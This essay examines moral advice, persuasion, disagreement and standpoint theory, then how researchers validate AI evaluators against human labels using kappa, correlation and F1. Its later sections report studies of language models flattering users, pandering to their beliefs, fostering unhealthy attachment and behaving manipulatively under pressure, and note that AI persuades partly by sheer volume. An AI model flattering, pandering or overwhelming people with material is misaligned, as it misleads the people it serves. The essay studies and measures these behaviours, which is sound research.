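A second study, with 490 people, tested whether an advisor's record affects how much its advice sways people. Participants answered a dilemma, asked an AI for advice on other problems, and then saw its advice on the original dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the AI to be useless. For example, when asked how to deal with lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the bad advisor's advice about 70 points lower than the good advisor's, but it moved their answers about as much. Selfish and altruistic advice pulled answers about 24 points apart when it came from the good advisor and about 29 points apart when it came from the bad one, a difference that could easily be chance.

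The advice in the third study, which had 663 participants, always favoured the selfish option, but the reasons given for it varied. Some participants read the original arguments, some read a bare recommendation padded out with a restatement of the dilemma, and some read absurd arguments, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding the original arguments made no detectable difference. The absurd arguments moved people about 7 points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people judge each response separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

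That is a problem for Nguyen's cases, in which people learn from experience that an advisor's arguments are good and trust it more as a result. These participants formed accurate opinions of the advisor but didn't use them, and good arguments had no more effect than the absence of bad ones. The restated dilemma did mention the $300 again, which may have been persuasive in itself, and the participants were only moving a slider rather than actually selling a laptop. But *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found a gap between trust and influence. People trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones and still shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice.

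AI systems can also be more persuasive than very skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for ten positions on British policy. Members of the public rated their agreement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary online workers could earn a £10 bonus for doing well, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the positions by vote and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The figures below are in points on this scale and compare each group with people who chatted about something non-political.

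| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | How much further AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

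The likely explanation is that the AI produced more material. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An AI limited to human length and speed lost its lead over the coached debaters. Shortening the AI's case probably didn't make it less sound, so part of what won people over was the amount of material rather than its soundness.

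This weakens the challenger test. Suppose Scott could persuade you 50% of the time when he is right and 10% of the time when he is wrong. Being persuaded would then favour his view by a likelihood ratio of 5. If an AI could persuade you 80% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, the ratio would be only 1.3. These numbers are made up, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied policy rather than moral principles. They also didn't measure how well the AI would have argued for the opposite positions. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, though, the same model's arguments moved people in both directions, and at most one direction can have been a correction.

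Some evidence points the other way. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's factual claims passed an accuracy test, so people can be persuaded without being misinformed. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after learning true facts may well have improved their view. But a speaker can state only true facts and still mislead by leaving others out, and in the dispute about promises, both sides already accept the facts.

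A challenger's record of changing minds is better evidence if the changes last after an equally able opponent has replied. It is also better evidence if, a month later, you can state in your own words the consideration that changed your mind and still find it convincing. You would still be using your own judgement, but no longer in the middle of a conversation with a very fluent partner.

### Disagreement

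You and an advisor may argue and still disagree. The philosopher David Christensen proposed that, when deciding how much someone's disagreement should count, you should assess them in a way that doesn't depend on the reasoning in dispute. In his example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first friend can't dismiss the second's answer by arguing that the share is $43, so the second must have made a mistake. But the first could dismiss an answer of $450, which is more than the whole bill, because anyone can see that it is absurd without relying on either calculation.

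In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga showed what goes wrong without such a rule. Suppose you and a friend who is equally good at judging races call a long series of close ones by eye and never learn the official results. If you took each disagreement as a sign that your friend was probably wrong, you would eventually conclude that you were the better judge, on no evidence but your own verdicts. A panel makes the same mistake if it drops advisors for disagreeing with it about promises and then concludes that it is the better judge.

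Christensen's rule works only if you still have enough grounds for judging an advisor after you set the disputed reasoning aside. Elga thought that on questions such as abortion you may not. He imagined two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights belong in the correct moral theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so even apart from their disagreement about abortion itself, she doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right. If Ann set the related questions aside too, she would be ignoring so many of her moral beliefs that there may be no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be.

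If Elga is right, Ann can keep her view despite Beth's disagreement, because she never counted Beth as her equal on moral questions. But this reasoning also implies that the more you disagree with somebody, the less their disagreement has to trouble you. A member of a cult could use it to dismiss everybody outside the cult. And even if Ann may keep her view, Beth's supposed unreliability is no evidence for it, since Ann inferred that unreliability from her own moral beliefs.

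The promise dispute is different because Ross and the utilitarians agree about trivial appointments, serious accidents, and most of what people ought to do in ordinary life. The panel can therefore assess a utilitarian on those cases, and may well find that the utilitarian judges them as sensibly as its own members do. If so, by Christensen's rule, the disagreement about one extra unit of good should lower the panel's confidence in its principle.

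### Why no credential satisfies everyone

Nguyen thinks McGrath asked for more than Cholbi did. Cholbi asked whether a person could find a good advisor for their own use. McGrath's eye exam would be a credential that all parties to a dispute accept, so they could settle the dispute by asking the people who hold the credential. Nguyen calls this a *public license*. He thinks individuals can often find good advisors even on a cognitive island, but that a public license there is impossible as long as people disagree substantially.

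You consider Scott a better moral judge because you found his arguments good, so someone who found them bad has no reason to accept your report. Even people who agree on who the experts are may rank them differently, as libertarians and progressives do with economists. A community whose members think alike can issue its own license, but the license won't persuade outsiders. The panel could certify one AI system and its utilitarian neighbours could certify another, but neither group would learn anything new about promises by comparing the certificates.

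Opposing sides may still agree that some advisors are unfit. The panel and its neighbours would both reject an advisor that misreads the terms of a promise or contradicts itself from one day to the next. But this doesn't help them choose among the remaining advisors.

### Runaway echo chambers

Nguyen's cases also work for people whose moral judgement is terrible. Racists can have a friend who reaches racist conclusions faster than they do, explains their resentments better than they can, and challenges them to go further. They then have the same grounds for trusting that friend as you have for trusting Samantha, Judith and Scott. Nguyen calls the result a *runaway personal echo chamber*, and says that you are at risk of one when three conditions hold:

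1. You rely on other experts to check and reinforce your own abilities and beliefs.
2. You use those same abilities and beliefs to judge who is an expert.
3. You have no check on your own failures, or those of your experts, that works independently of your abilities.

Other accounts of echo chambers usually blame somebody. In one well-known study, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described conservative broadcasters who deliberately turned their audience against other sources. In Nguyen's account, an echo chamber can form without manipulation or laziness. A careful person who seeks out advice and tests advisors as well as they can may go further wrong as a result, and he suspects people will go wrong faster as technology gives them more advisors to choose from. For example, a panel that can test twenty AI systems in an afternoon has a good chance of finding one that shares all its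 mistakes.

He sees no easy remedy. One proposal is to stop filtering and listen to everyone equally. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this improved people's beliefs only if more confident people were more often right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

Nguyen concludes that advisors can refine moral judgement that is already roughly sound but cannot correct judgement that is badly wrong. The simulations by von Sydow and colleagues had a similar result. Most people's judgement is presumably sound on some topics and not on others. Advisors chosen for agreeing with them will tend to agree with them on both kinds of topic, so people can't use that agreement to work out where their own judgement is sound.

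## Comparing the problem with the objections to standpoint theory

People whose lives differ from yours may be able to show you where your judgement is unsound. If you weren't sure whether a costume was racially insensitive, as in Nguyen's example, it would be natural to ask people of other races. *Standpoint theory* is a more systematic version of this idea. Feminist philosophers and sociologists developed it from the 1970s, starting from the Marxist view that workers are better placed than owners to understand capitalism. Standpoint theorists have to explain how anyone can tell whose view is better, and critics say they can do so only by arguing in a circle.

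### What standpoint theorists claim

Standpoint theorists hold that knowledge is *socially situated*, meaning that someone's class, race, sex or disability affects what they notice, what they think to ask and what evidence they come across. They also hold that a marginalised position can give people an advantage on some questions, especially about how a society treats those with little power. They call this advantage *epistemic privilege*. One argument for it is that the weak have to understand the strong to get by, while the strong can manage without understanding the weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives the example of New Zealand, where Māori people had to learn English to survive colonisation but the colonists did not have to learn Māori.

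A position alone gives someone a *perspective*, but the advantage comes from a *standpoint*, which takes critical work, usually with others, on how power affects what people experience and believe. In *consciousness-raising*, for example, people meet in groups, compare their experiences and look for shared patterns and their social causes. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, points out that an automatic advantage could not explain why some marginalised people sincerely accept ideologies that oppress them.

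Some claims of privilege are easy to check. In an example by Terri Elliot, one person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. Suppose the wheelchair user and the building's manager each list the places that a wheelchair can't reach. Anybody can then push an empty wheelchair along the routes and measure the doorways. The result doesn't depend on whose side the tester takes, and it could show that the wheelchair user is wrong, for example if she listed a door that is wide enough. If her list is more accurate, she has an advantage in judging barriers in buildings, but it doesn't follow that she is right about how much the owner should spend on removing them.

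### The bias paradox

Louise Antony described the *bias paradox* in 1993. Feminist researchers had criticised other scientists for being biased, but had also argued that bias is inevitable and can even be useful. If everyone is biased, it is unclear what was wrong with the other scientists' bias.

Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets out the argument in two versions. The first tries to derive a contradiction:

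1. All knowledge is situated.
2. Some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
3. If some standpoints are less partial and less distorted, then not all knowledge is situated.

The second version replaces the last premise with the claim that if all knowledge is situated, nobody can know that some standpoints are less partial and less distorted. Standpoint theorists would then be asserting something that nobody could know, though they would not be contradicting themselves.

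Premise 3 is doubtful. Every photograph is taken from somewhere, but some show more of a building than others. The second version is harder to answer, because you can't tell which photograph shows more unless you know something about the building from another source.

### The circularity objection

The bias paradox is about whether there can be any standard for ranking standpoints, and the circularity objection is about where that standard comes from. Bhikhu Parekh made the circularity objection against Marx in 1982. If social theorists can never rise above a class point of view, then Marx's theory about which class sees society most truly must itself come from a class point of view, and that can only be the workers'. Marx would then be relying on the workers' point of view to show that it is the truest. Helen Longino raised a similar difficulty for standpoint theory in 1993. You need a social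 theory to find out which standpoint is privileged, and you can justify that theory only from a standpoint.

Natalie Ashton argued in 2019 and 2020 that standpoint theory is a form of relativism. If justification always depends on a social perspective, then so does the justification for ranking one perspective above another. People can still rank standpoints on her view, but not on neutral grounds. Cormick (2022), in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?*, replied that this leads into a dilemma, which one can write out in four steps:

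1. If every justification depends on a standpoint, so does the justification for ranking standpoints.
2. People can then justify a standpoint's superiority only from that same standpoint, which is circular.
3. A circular justification gives nobody a reason to adopt the standpoint.
4. If people can instead recognise the better standpoint on neutral grounds, because they can find out the truth without it, then they don't need it.

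Step 1 is hard to reject, because exempting rankings looks arbitrary. The Marxist Michael Löwy held that social scientists cannot settle their disagreements on neutral grounds, but he thought the workers' standpoint was more reliable because workers need the truth, while illusions help the bourgeoisie keep its power. Cormick asks why this argument should be any more neutral than ordinary sociology. The argument assumes that workers are oppressed, which is itself a disputed sociological claim. A conservative might reply that workers benefit from private property because it increases what society produces.

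Step 2 leaves out the possibility that a ranking depends on a standpoint other than the one it favours. A delivery driver, a parent with a pram and the building's manager all see the building differently, but after walking round it they may agree that the wheelchair user's list is the best. Their agreement isn't circular, even though none of them is neutral. Cormick himself says only that a standpoint might end up being used to assess itself. The preference for a standpoint is circular if only people who already have that standpoint accept the reasons for preferring it.

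Step 3 is right about outsiders. Catharine Saint-Croix observed that circular justifications will do little to convince people in power to change their ways. People who already have the standpoint might still be justified in trusting it, as Alston thought we are in trusting our senses, but they would have no independent reason to give someone who doubts it.

Parekh supplied the argument for step 4 when he wrote that Marx must already have known what capitalism was like, or he could not have concluded that only the workers' point of view reveals it. This is a good objection to the word "only", but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that some standpoints do better than others. Cormick's comparison with a clock helps to explain why. You can check a clock only if you sometimes know the time without it, but once you have checked it, it is useful whenever you have no other way to tell the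 time.

Cormick therefore proposes that people use the results of past research, which they can assess neutrally, to decide which standpoints to adopt in future research. His example comes from José Medina, who discusses mock-jury experiments by Samuel Sommers. Half the juries were all white, and half had both white and Black members. The mixed juries raised concerns about racism in the case more often, and white jurors in those juries were more likely to raise them than Black jurors. Medina takes it as known that racism exists and infers that mixed groups are more sensitive to it.

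This avoids the circularity, but how much it proves depends on how often the concerns were justified. A jury that suspected racism in every case would raise it most often. To measure sensitivity properly, you would need some cases in which racism played a part, some in which it didn't, and a way to tell them apart without relying on the juries. Cormick accepts that a few experiments in artificial conditions fall well short of showing that diverse research communities do better in general. He also considers the objection that Medina should not take the existence of racism for granted, and replies that people who take nothing for granted can't give anyone a reason to adopt a standpoint.

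### Ranking standpoints without a neutral judge

Rolin (2006), in *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology*, tries to explain how a standard can be socially situated and still useful. She thinks the paradox arises from assuming that an impartial standard must rest on basic beliefs that owe nothing to anyone's social position. She prefers a contextualist theory of justification that draws on Michael Williams. On this theory, people are entitled to take some beliefs for granted until somebody challenges them, and must then defend or change them. Those default beliefs can serve as the standard for comparing standpoints, and the claim that one standpoint is better becomes a hypothesis that researchers can test. Engqvist worries that this view makes justification depend too much on which challenges happen to come up and too little on how things are. If nobody in a research group questions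 a shared prejudice, every member is entitled to take it for granted.

Engqvist's own solution is to distinguish two kinds of justification. A belief is *subjectively justified* if it fits with the person's other beliefs. It is *objectively justified* if that subjective justification is also truth-conducive, meaning roughly that it makes the belief likely to be true. In his example, a company asks its staff whether skin colour affects anyone's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white man from a wealthy family who has an important job there, says no, because he is certain none of his colleagues would discriminate. Henry, a cleaner who is a person of colour, says yes, because he believes many people of colour never get the education they would need. Each answer fits the man's other beliefs, but Engqvist counts only Henry's as objectively justified. Everybody's knowledge can therefore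 depend on their circumstances even though some circumstances lead to the truth more often than others.

This removes the contradiction, but Magnus presumably thinks his reasons are good too. Engqvist leaves open how to decide who actually has the privilege, so he doesn't fully answer the second version of the paradox, which was about whether anyone could know.

Michaelian (2008), in *Privileged Standpoints/Reliable Processes*, treats a standpoint as a way of forming beliefs, such as letting the lives of marginalised people determine what researchers ask. On his account, a standpoint is privileged if it reliably leads to true beliefs, though he would also give weight to how useful those beliefs are to marginalised people. Reliability depends on the topic, the environment and the alternatives, so anyone who claims that a standpoint is privileged has to specify all three. People can detect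 this reliability without adopting the standpoint, for example by seeing whether actions based on its results succeed. Michaelian contrasts this with older versions of standpoint theory, such as Nancy Hartsock's, in which nobody can establish the favoured worldview independently and only that worldview explains why the standpoint is privileged. He also complains that researchers often don't make clear exactly which positions are supposed to have the advantage.

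Antony's answer to the paradox was similar. She proposed that researchers find out which biases lead people towards the truth and which lead them away from it. Children, for instance, may be able to learn grammar only because an inborn bias steers them towards certain rules.

Ashton doesn't need a neutral ranking of standpoints. A relativist of her kind can consider some standpoints better than others, as long as she admits that she ranks them from her own. She could add that if nobody has neutral reasons, standpoint theorists are no worse off than their critics. This position is consistent, but it may concede too much, because the test with the empty wheelchair gives a reason that the manager and the wheelchair user can both accept, whether or not it is neutral in some deeper sense.

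### Who has achieved a standpoint

*Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole 2023) defends epistemic privilege by comparing it with expertise. Someone has an advantage on a question if they have more evidence about it or reason better with the evidence they have. Marginalised people tend to have more evidence about marginalisation because of what happens to them, and Toole thinks consciousness-raising then works like a doctor's training. A patient with a flushed face and a racing heart may suspect panic attacks, while a doctor suspects high blood pressure. Likewise, someone who has the concept of *colourism* (discrimination based on shade of skin) is more likely to notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones. Both examples are convincing partly because anyone can check them, by measuring the patient's blood pressure or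 counting the covers.

Toole admits that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint, and a careless answer would repeat the panel's mistake. Suppose a group's leaders count members as having achieved the standpoint only if they accept the leaders' analysis, and attribute any disagreement to false consciousness. Every member they count will then endorse the analysis, whether or not it is correct.

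The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has a related worry that achieving a standpoint may amount to agreeing with what academics in the humanities already think. He proposes dropping the requirement that a standpoint be achieved and defining a group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority vote among its members, which the academics could lose. Defenders of the achievement claim reply that a majority may have absorbed false beliefs about itself, and that a vote doesn't explain how people came to hold their views. Someone who shares both concerns could judge achievement by the work people have done, such as comparing their experiences and asking what shaped them, regardless of what they concluded.

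Tilton's account fits this suggestion, since she argues that men can achieve feminist standpoints, and white people Black feminist ones, if they work at it. She rejects the idea that socially dominant people can never overcome their ignorance of oppression they don't experience, and calls it an excuse for ignorance and silence. If she is right, outsiders can eventually examine the reasons for themselves. They shouldn't treat their change of mind as proof, though, because converts to a cult also report seeing things more clearly.

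### Choosing by position and choosing by agreement

The panel picked its advisor for what the advisor said, whereas standpoint theorists usually pick people for their position in society or their critical work, which leaves those people free to disagree with whoever picked them.

| | Choosing by position or critical work | Choosing by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing someone | Their experience, or how they have examined it | The content of their verdicts |
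| Can they contradict the person who chose them? | Yes | Rarely, on questions like the selection cases |
| Effect of a dissenting answer | A reason to look again | Removal from the pool |
| What needs justifying | That the position or work improves judgement | That the verdicts used for selection were right |
| When the argument becomes circular | When only people with the standpoint accept the reasons for preferring it | When people cite the advisor's approval as support for those verdicts |

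A manager who quotes someone because she agrees with him can easily pass this off as consulting her for her experience. Suppose a wheelchair user who tries out a building calls it accessible with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. If the manager asks one wheelchair user, chosen at random, and she approves, the likelihood ratio in favour of "accessible" is 9. Now suppose he asks twenty and quotes only one who approves. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one approves of an inaccessible building is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.14. A reader who learns only that a wheelchair user approved will think the manager consulted her for her experience.

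Freedom to disagree isn't enough to make someone a good source. If wheelchair users judged access no better than chance, the manager would learn nothing about access from their disagreement with him. Both methods therefore require a reason to think that the criterion picks out good judges, and both face Cormick's dilemma, which has the same form as Cholbi's argument that anyone who can identify a moral expert doesn't need one.

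The clock example suggests the same answer to Cholbi, provided that the expert's skill carries over from questions you can check to questions you can't. It probably does for the wheelchair user, because she bases all her answers on the same daily experience of steps and doors. It is much harder to say why an advisor who judges trivial appointments well would also judge well between 1,000 and 1,001 units of good.

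### Which replies help the panel

Rolin's reply lets the panel take its uncontested verdicts for granted, such as the one about the trivial appointment, but the panel has to defend the promise principle because the utilitarians challenge it. If the panel has removed every advisor that would object, the principle doesn't regain its default status just because the remaining advisors don't object.

Engqvist's distinction is less useful to the panel. The promise principle fits the panel's other beliefs, so the panel is subjectively justified in holding it. The advisor's agreement adds one more belief that fits, but leaves it just as uncertain whether the panel's justification is truth-conducive.

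On Ashton's view, the panel may say that its advisor judges well by the panel's own standards. This accurately describes an advisor chosen for agreement and doesn't beg the question, but it gives the panel's utilitarian neighbours no reason to change their minds.

The approach that Michaelian and Cormick share would help the panel most, because the panel would have to state on what topic, in what circumstances and compared with whom its advisor is reliable. It could do this for reading the terms of a promise correctly or for noticing that somebody had released the promiser. It can't treat successful action as a sign that the promise principle itself is true, because keeping the promise produces one unit less good and the two sides disagree about whether that counts as a failure.

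Toole's comparison with training would apply to an advisor that had learned to notice things others miss, if the panel could confirm some of what it noticed. Agreeing with the panel on ten cases isn't a sign of such training, since an advisor that noticed more than the panel would sometimes have disagreed with it.

### Whose judgements served as the measure

Someone who rejects epistemic privilege still has a reason to ask whose judgements the panel used to select its advisor, as long as they accept the weaker claim that people's lives affect what they notice.

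Suppose all the panel's members earn steady salaries. One of the ten cases concerns a day labourer who promised to repay a loan on Friday, found no work that week and couldn't pay. The members judge that he acted wrongly by making a promise he might not be able to keep. Someone who had lived on irregular wages might have asked whether the lender knew this and insisted on a date anyway. An advisor that considered this possibility might give a different verdict, and the panel would then remove it for poor judgement. Any advisor that passed would probably share the members' blind spot. Developers who grade AI evaluators against human labels have the same reason to ask who supplied the labels, particularly when the labellers disagree.

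The panel could add members with different experience before it judges the ten cases. Sommers's findings about white jurors suggest that new members may also change what the existing ones notice. If the enlarged panel disagreed about the labourer, it would at least learn that his case was a poor test for choosing an advisor.

Even a more varied panel might not settle the choice between 1,000 and 1,001 units of good, because no position in society obviously makes someone a better judge of it. People who have had to depend on others' promises might claim to be better judges, and so might people who have suffered because somebody else kept a promise. The panel would need a reason to prefer either group other than the group's agreement with the panel.

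## Reading the agreement scores of AI evaluators

The panel trusts its advisor because the two gave the same answers on ten cases. Researchers who use language models to grade other language models usually give the same reason for trusting the graders, but they use more cases and report the agreement as a number.

Researchers use AI evaluators because people can't read everything. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured how readily Google's Gemini models flatter and agree with users. The audit covered 8,830 responses, and human raters read 73 of them. Usually, people and a language model label the same sample of cases, and researchers calculate how well the labels agree. If the result satisfies them, the model grades everything else. If they would have replaced or adjusted the model after a poor result, the sample consists of selection cases, like the panel's ten.

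### Three measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases that the evaluator and the human judges label the same way. It can be high for a useless evaluator if one label is much more common. Suppose people judge 95 of 100 responses harmless and 5 harmful. An evaluator that calls everything harmless agrees with them 95% of the time but finds none of the harmful responses.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, p_e:

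κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement expected if each side used each label as often as it does now but the two sides labelled independently. In the example, people label 95% of the responses "harmless" and the evaluator labels all of them "harmless", so p_e is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and kappa is 0. If both sides had labelled about half the responses harmful and still agreed on 95% of all responses, p_e would be about 0.5 and kappa about 0.9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

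For scores on a scale, researchers often report a *correlation*. Pearson's correlation is 1 if the evaluator's scores plotted against the human scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to rankings. Neither changes if the evaluator adds a constant to every score, so an evaluator that marks every essay exactly one point higher than a teacher does has a correlation of 1 with the teacher, although the two never give the same mark.

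### An agreement of 92%

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a language model's support for a claim shifts towards whatever the user seems to believe. A model that changes its answer because the user has offered new evidence isn't pandering, so they used an AI evaluator to find and remove prompts that contained new evidence. To check this evaluator, they compared its labels with the median human rating on 77 prompts:

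| | Raters: new evidence | Raters: no new evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: new evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator: no new evidence | 5 | 71 | 76 |
| Total | 5 | 72 | 77 |

The two sides agree on 71 of the 77 prompts, or 92%. The agreement expected by chance is

p_e = (1/77 × 5/77) + (76/77 × 72/77) = 0.9238

and since p_o is 0.9221, kappa is −0.0017/0.0762, or about −0.02. An evaluator that never flagged anything would have agreed with the raters slightly more often, on 72 prompts out of 77.

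The evaluator's only job was to find prompts with new evidence, and it found none of the five that the raters identified. The 92% agreement alone doesn't reveal this. But the result doesn't show that the evaluator is bad either. It flagged only one prompt, and if that prompt had been one of the raters' five, kappa would have been 0.32. Some raters also said they found the task confusing, so the five prompts may be their mistakes. Botas and colleagues published these counts and call the comparison uninformative. They correctly point out that kappa tends to be low when nearly every label is the same, but their sample also contained too few positive cases to show whether the evaluator can find one.

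The damage is probably limited here, because the researchers told the AI models that wrote the prompts to avoid new evidence. It would be much worse for an evaluator that looks for rare but dangerous behaviour. Readers of such a validation should ask for the four counts in the table, especially how many of the human-flagged cases the evaluator also flagged.

### Replacing a human annotator

It is hard to say how high a kappa or a correlation should be, because people also disagree with one another. In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the *alternative annotator test* to decide when a model may replace human annotators (people who label cases). The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the other annotators. If the model generally does at least as well as the annotators, researchers have a reason to use it.

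Botas and colleagues adapted this test for the evaluator that estimates how confident a response sounds about a claim. A left-out human's ratings correlated with those of the other raters at 0.51, and the evaluator's at 0.72. For a second evaluator, which estimates what the user believes, the correlations were 0.77 for the human and 0.82 for the evaluator, a difference that could be due to chance.

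The first result is less impressive than it looks because many of the human raters seem to have skimmed the material, and a model that processes the whole text should be able to beat people who skim it. People submitted 71% of the ratings in less time than it takes to read the material at 250 words a minute. Only 45% of the ratings passed both required attention checks, and the researchers discarded the rest. The median annotator spent 49 seconds on an item, while the median item takes about 82 seconds to read.

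The comparison also rewards an evaluator for matching a group instead of a person. The evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with individual ratings but 0.77 with the median rating for each item, because combining several people's ratings cancels some of their random errors. It doesn't cancel errors they share. Suppose the panel's five members share a mistaken view of promises, but each sometimes misapplies it. A mimic that never misapplies it will predict the other four members' verdicts better than the fifth member does, so it passes the test. A tracker that avoids the shared mistake will do worse, and may fail.

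Botas and colleagues also ran checks that needed no raters. They had the evaluator score the same response for a claim and for its negation, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun" and "The Earth does not orbit the Sun". The two probabilities should add up to 1, and on average their sum was off by only 0.03. This evidence that the evaluator is consistent doesn't depend on how carefully the raters read. Together with the human ratings, it supports using the evaluator to estimate how confident a response would sound to readers like the raters, but not to judge whether the response is right.

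### What a good overall score can leave out

An evaluator can agree with people about whether something happened without agreeing about how much. In Keough's audit, the evaluator was another Gemini model, and its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.78 with the consensus of five human raters. It agreed with the consensus on 70 of the 73 responses. The raters had found nine of the responses sycophantic (flattering the user or agreeing too readily), and the evaluator caught six. With so few positive cases, this kappa is very uncertain. One more miss would have reduced it to 0.69, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

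The evaluator and the raters also scored how sycophantic each response was, from 1 to 5, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.23. The raters didn't agree much among themselves either, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.58 for the verdict and 0.21 for the five-point score. Keough rightly concludes that the 0.78 is evidence about the verdicts and not about the severity scores. It supports the claim that the evaluator can usually reproduce these five people's verdicts on such responses.

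Those five people were Keough, three members of his family and one other person he knew. He discloses this and treats their ratings as a check on consistency, not as the truth. He also withdrew a higher figure for agreement among the humans, 0.71, because he could not reproduce it. It seems to have come from an early draft that used 18 responses and three raters, after leaving out a fourth who agreed with nobody. Selecting human raters in this way repeats the panel's mistake.

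Agreement on scores can also hide disagreement about reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 language models on 904 scenarios designed to tempt them into dishonest, unsafe or manipulative behaviour. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions having been through a startup accelerator, and the model should maintain its criticism unless the user gives a better reason to change its mind. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5. To validate its scores, five people scored each of 50 conversations, of which 12 were clear passes, 8 clear failures and 30 borderline. The average human score correlated with Claude's at 0.84 and was within a point of it in 84% of cases.

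The people and the model also ticked which good and bad behaviours they had seen. Petrova and Burden compared these lists using the F1 score, which combines the fraction of the model's ticks that the human majority also made and the fraction of the majority's ticks that the model also made. The F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.69 for good behaviours and 0.11 for bad ones. So the evaluator and the raters often gave a conversation a similar score while faulting it for different things. Petrova and Burden suggest that the criteria may have been ambiguous or the form confusing. Whatever the cause, the study supports using Claude to predict roughly what score such raters would give, but not to explain what a model did wrong. Two graders who score for different reasons may also disagree on new kinds of cases, so a high correlation on 50 conversations is weaker evidence of future agreement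 than it seems.

An evaluator's average agreement with humans over many topics can hide poor agreement on one. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by claiming human feelings or presenting themselves as a substitute for friends. Its main evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, checked responses against nine requirements, one of which forbids unsolicited praise. In a first study of 90 responses, it agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. A second study used 20 responses for each requirement and included evaluators from two other companies. The table gives percent agreement, with kappa in brackets.

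| Who is compared | All nine requirements | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 86.7% (0.73) | 90.0% (0.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and a human | 82.2% (0.65) | 70.0% (0.44) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and a human | 79.4% (0.59) | 65.0% (0.33) |
| GPT-5.4 and a human | 71.7% (0.44) | 65.0% (0.38) |

Twenty responses is a small sample, but all three evaluators fall well short of the humans on flattery. They agree more with one another, with a kappa for flattery between 0.68 and 0.82 for pairs of evaluators across the full set of responses. The three models seem to share an idea of excessive praise that differs from the annotators'.

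Keough found something similar. His human raters treated flattering the user and going along with the user's request as almost the same fault, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two scores. Four AI evaluators from three companies treated them as mostly separate, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.41. Keough reasonably takes this as evidence that the separation isn't a quirk of one model, but models that learned from similar text may share quirks. The models may also be right and the people wrong. Agreement statistics can't settle this, because they only measure how closely one group's labels match another's.

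For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that the three evaluators in EUDAIMONIA rank the tested models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96. They would also do so if they shared a mistake. Huang and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement. This is a sensible way to write clear instructions, but it partly guaranteed that Claude would agree with them. Comparing Claude with the separate annotators was a better test, though the annotators belonged to the same research group. Their labels support using Claude in their place on most of the requirements, but not for counting how often a model flatters people.

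### Whether the labels record anyone's opinion

All these validations treat the human label as the standard. Developers do the same when they train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone asking how to combine people's ratings should first ask whether the ratings express preferences at all.

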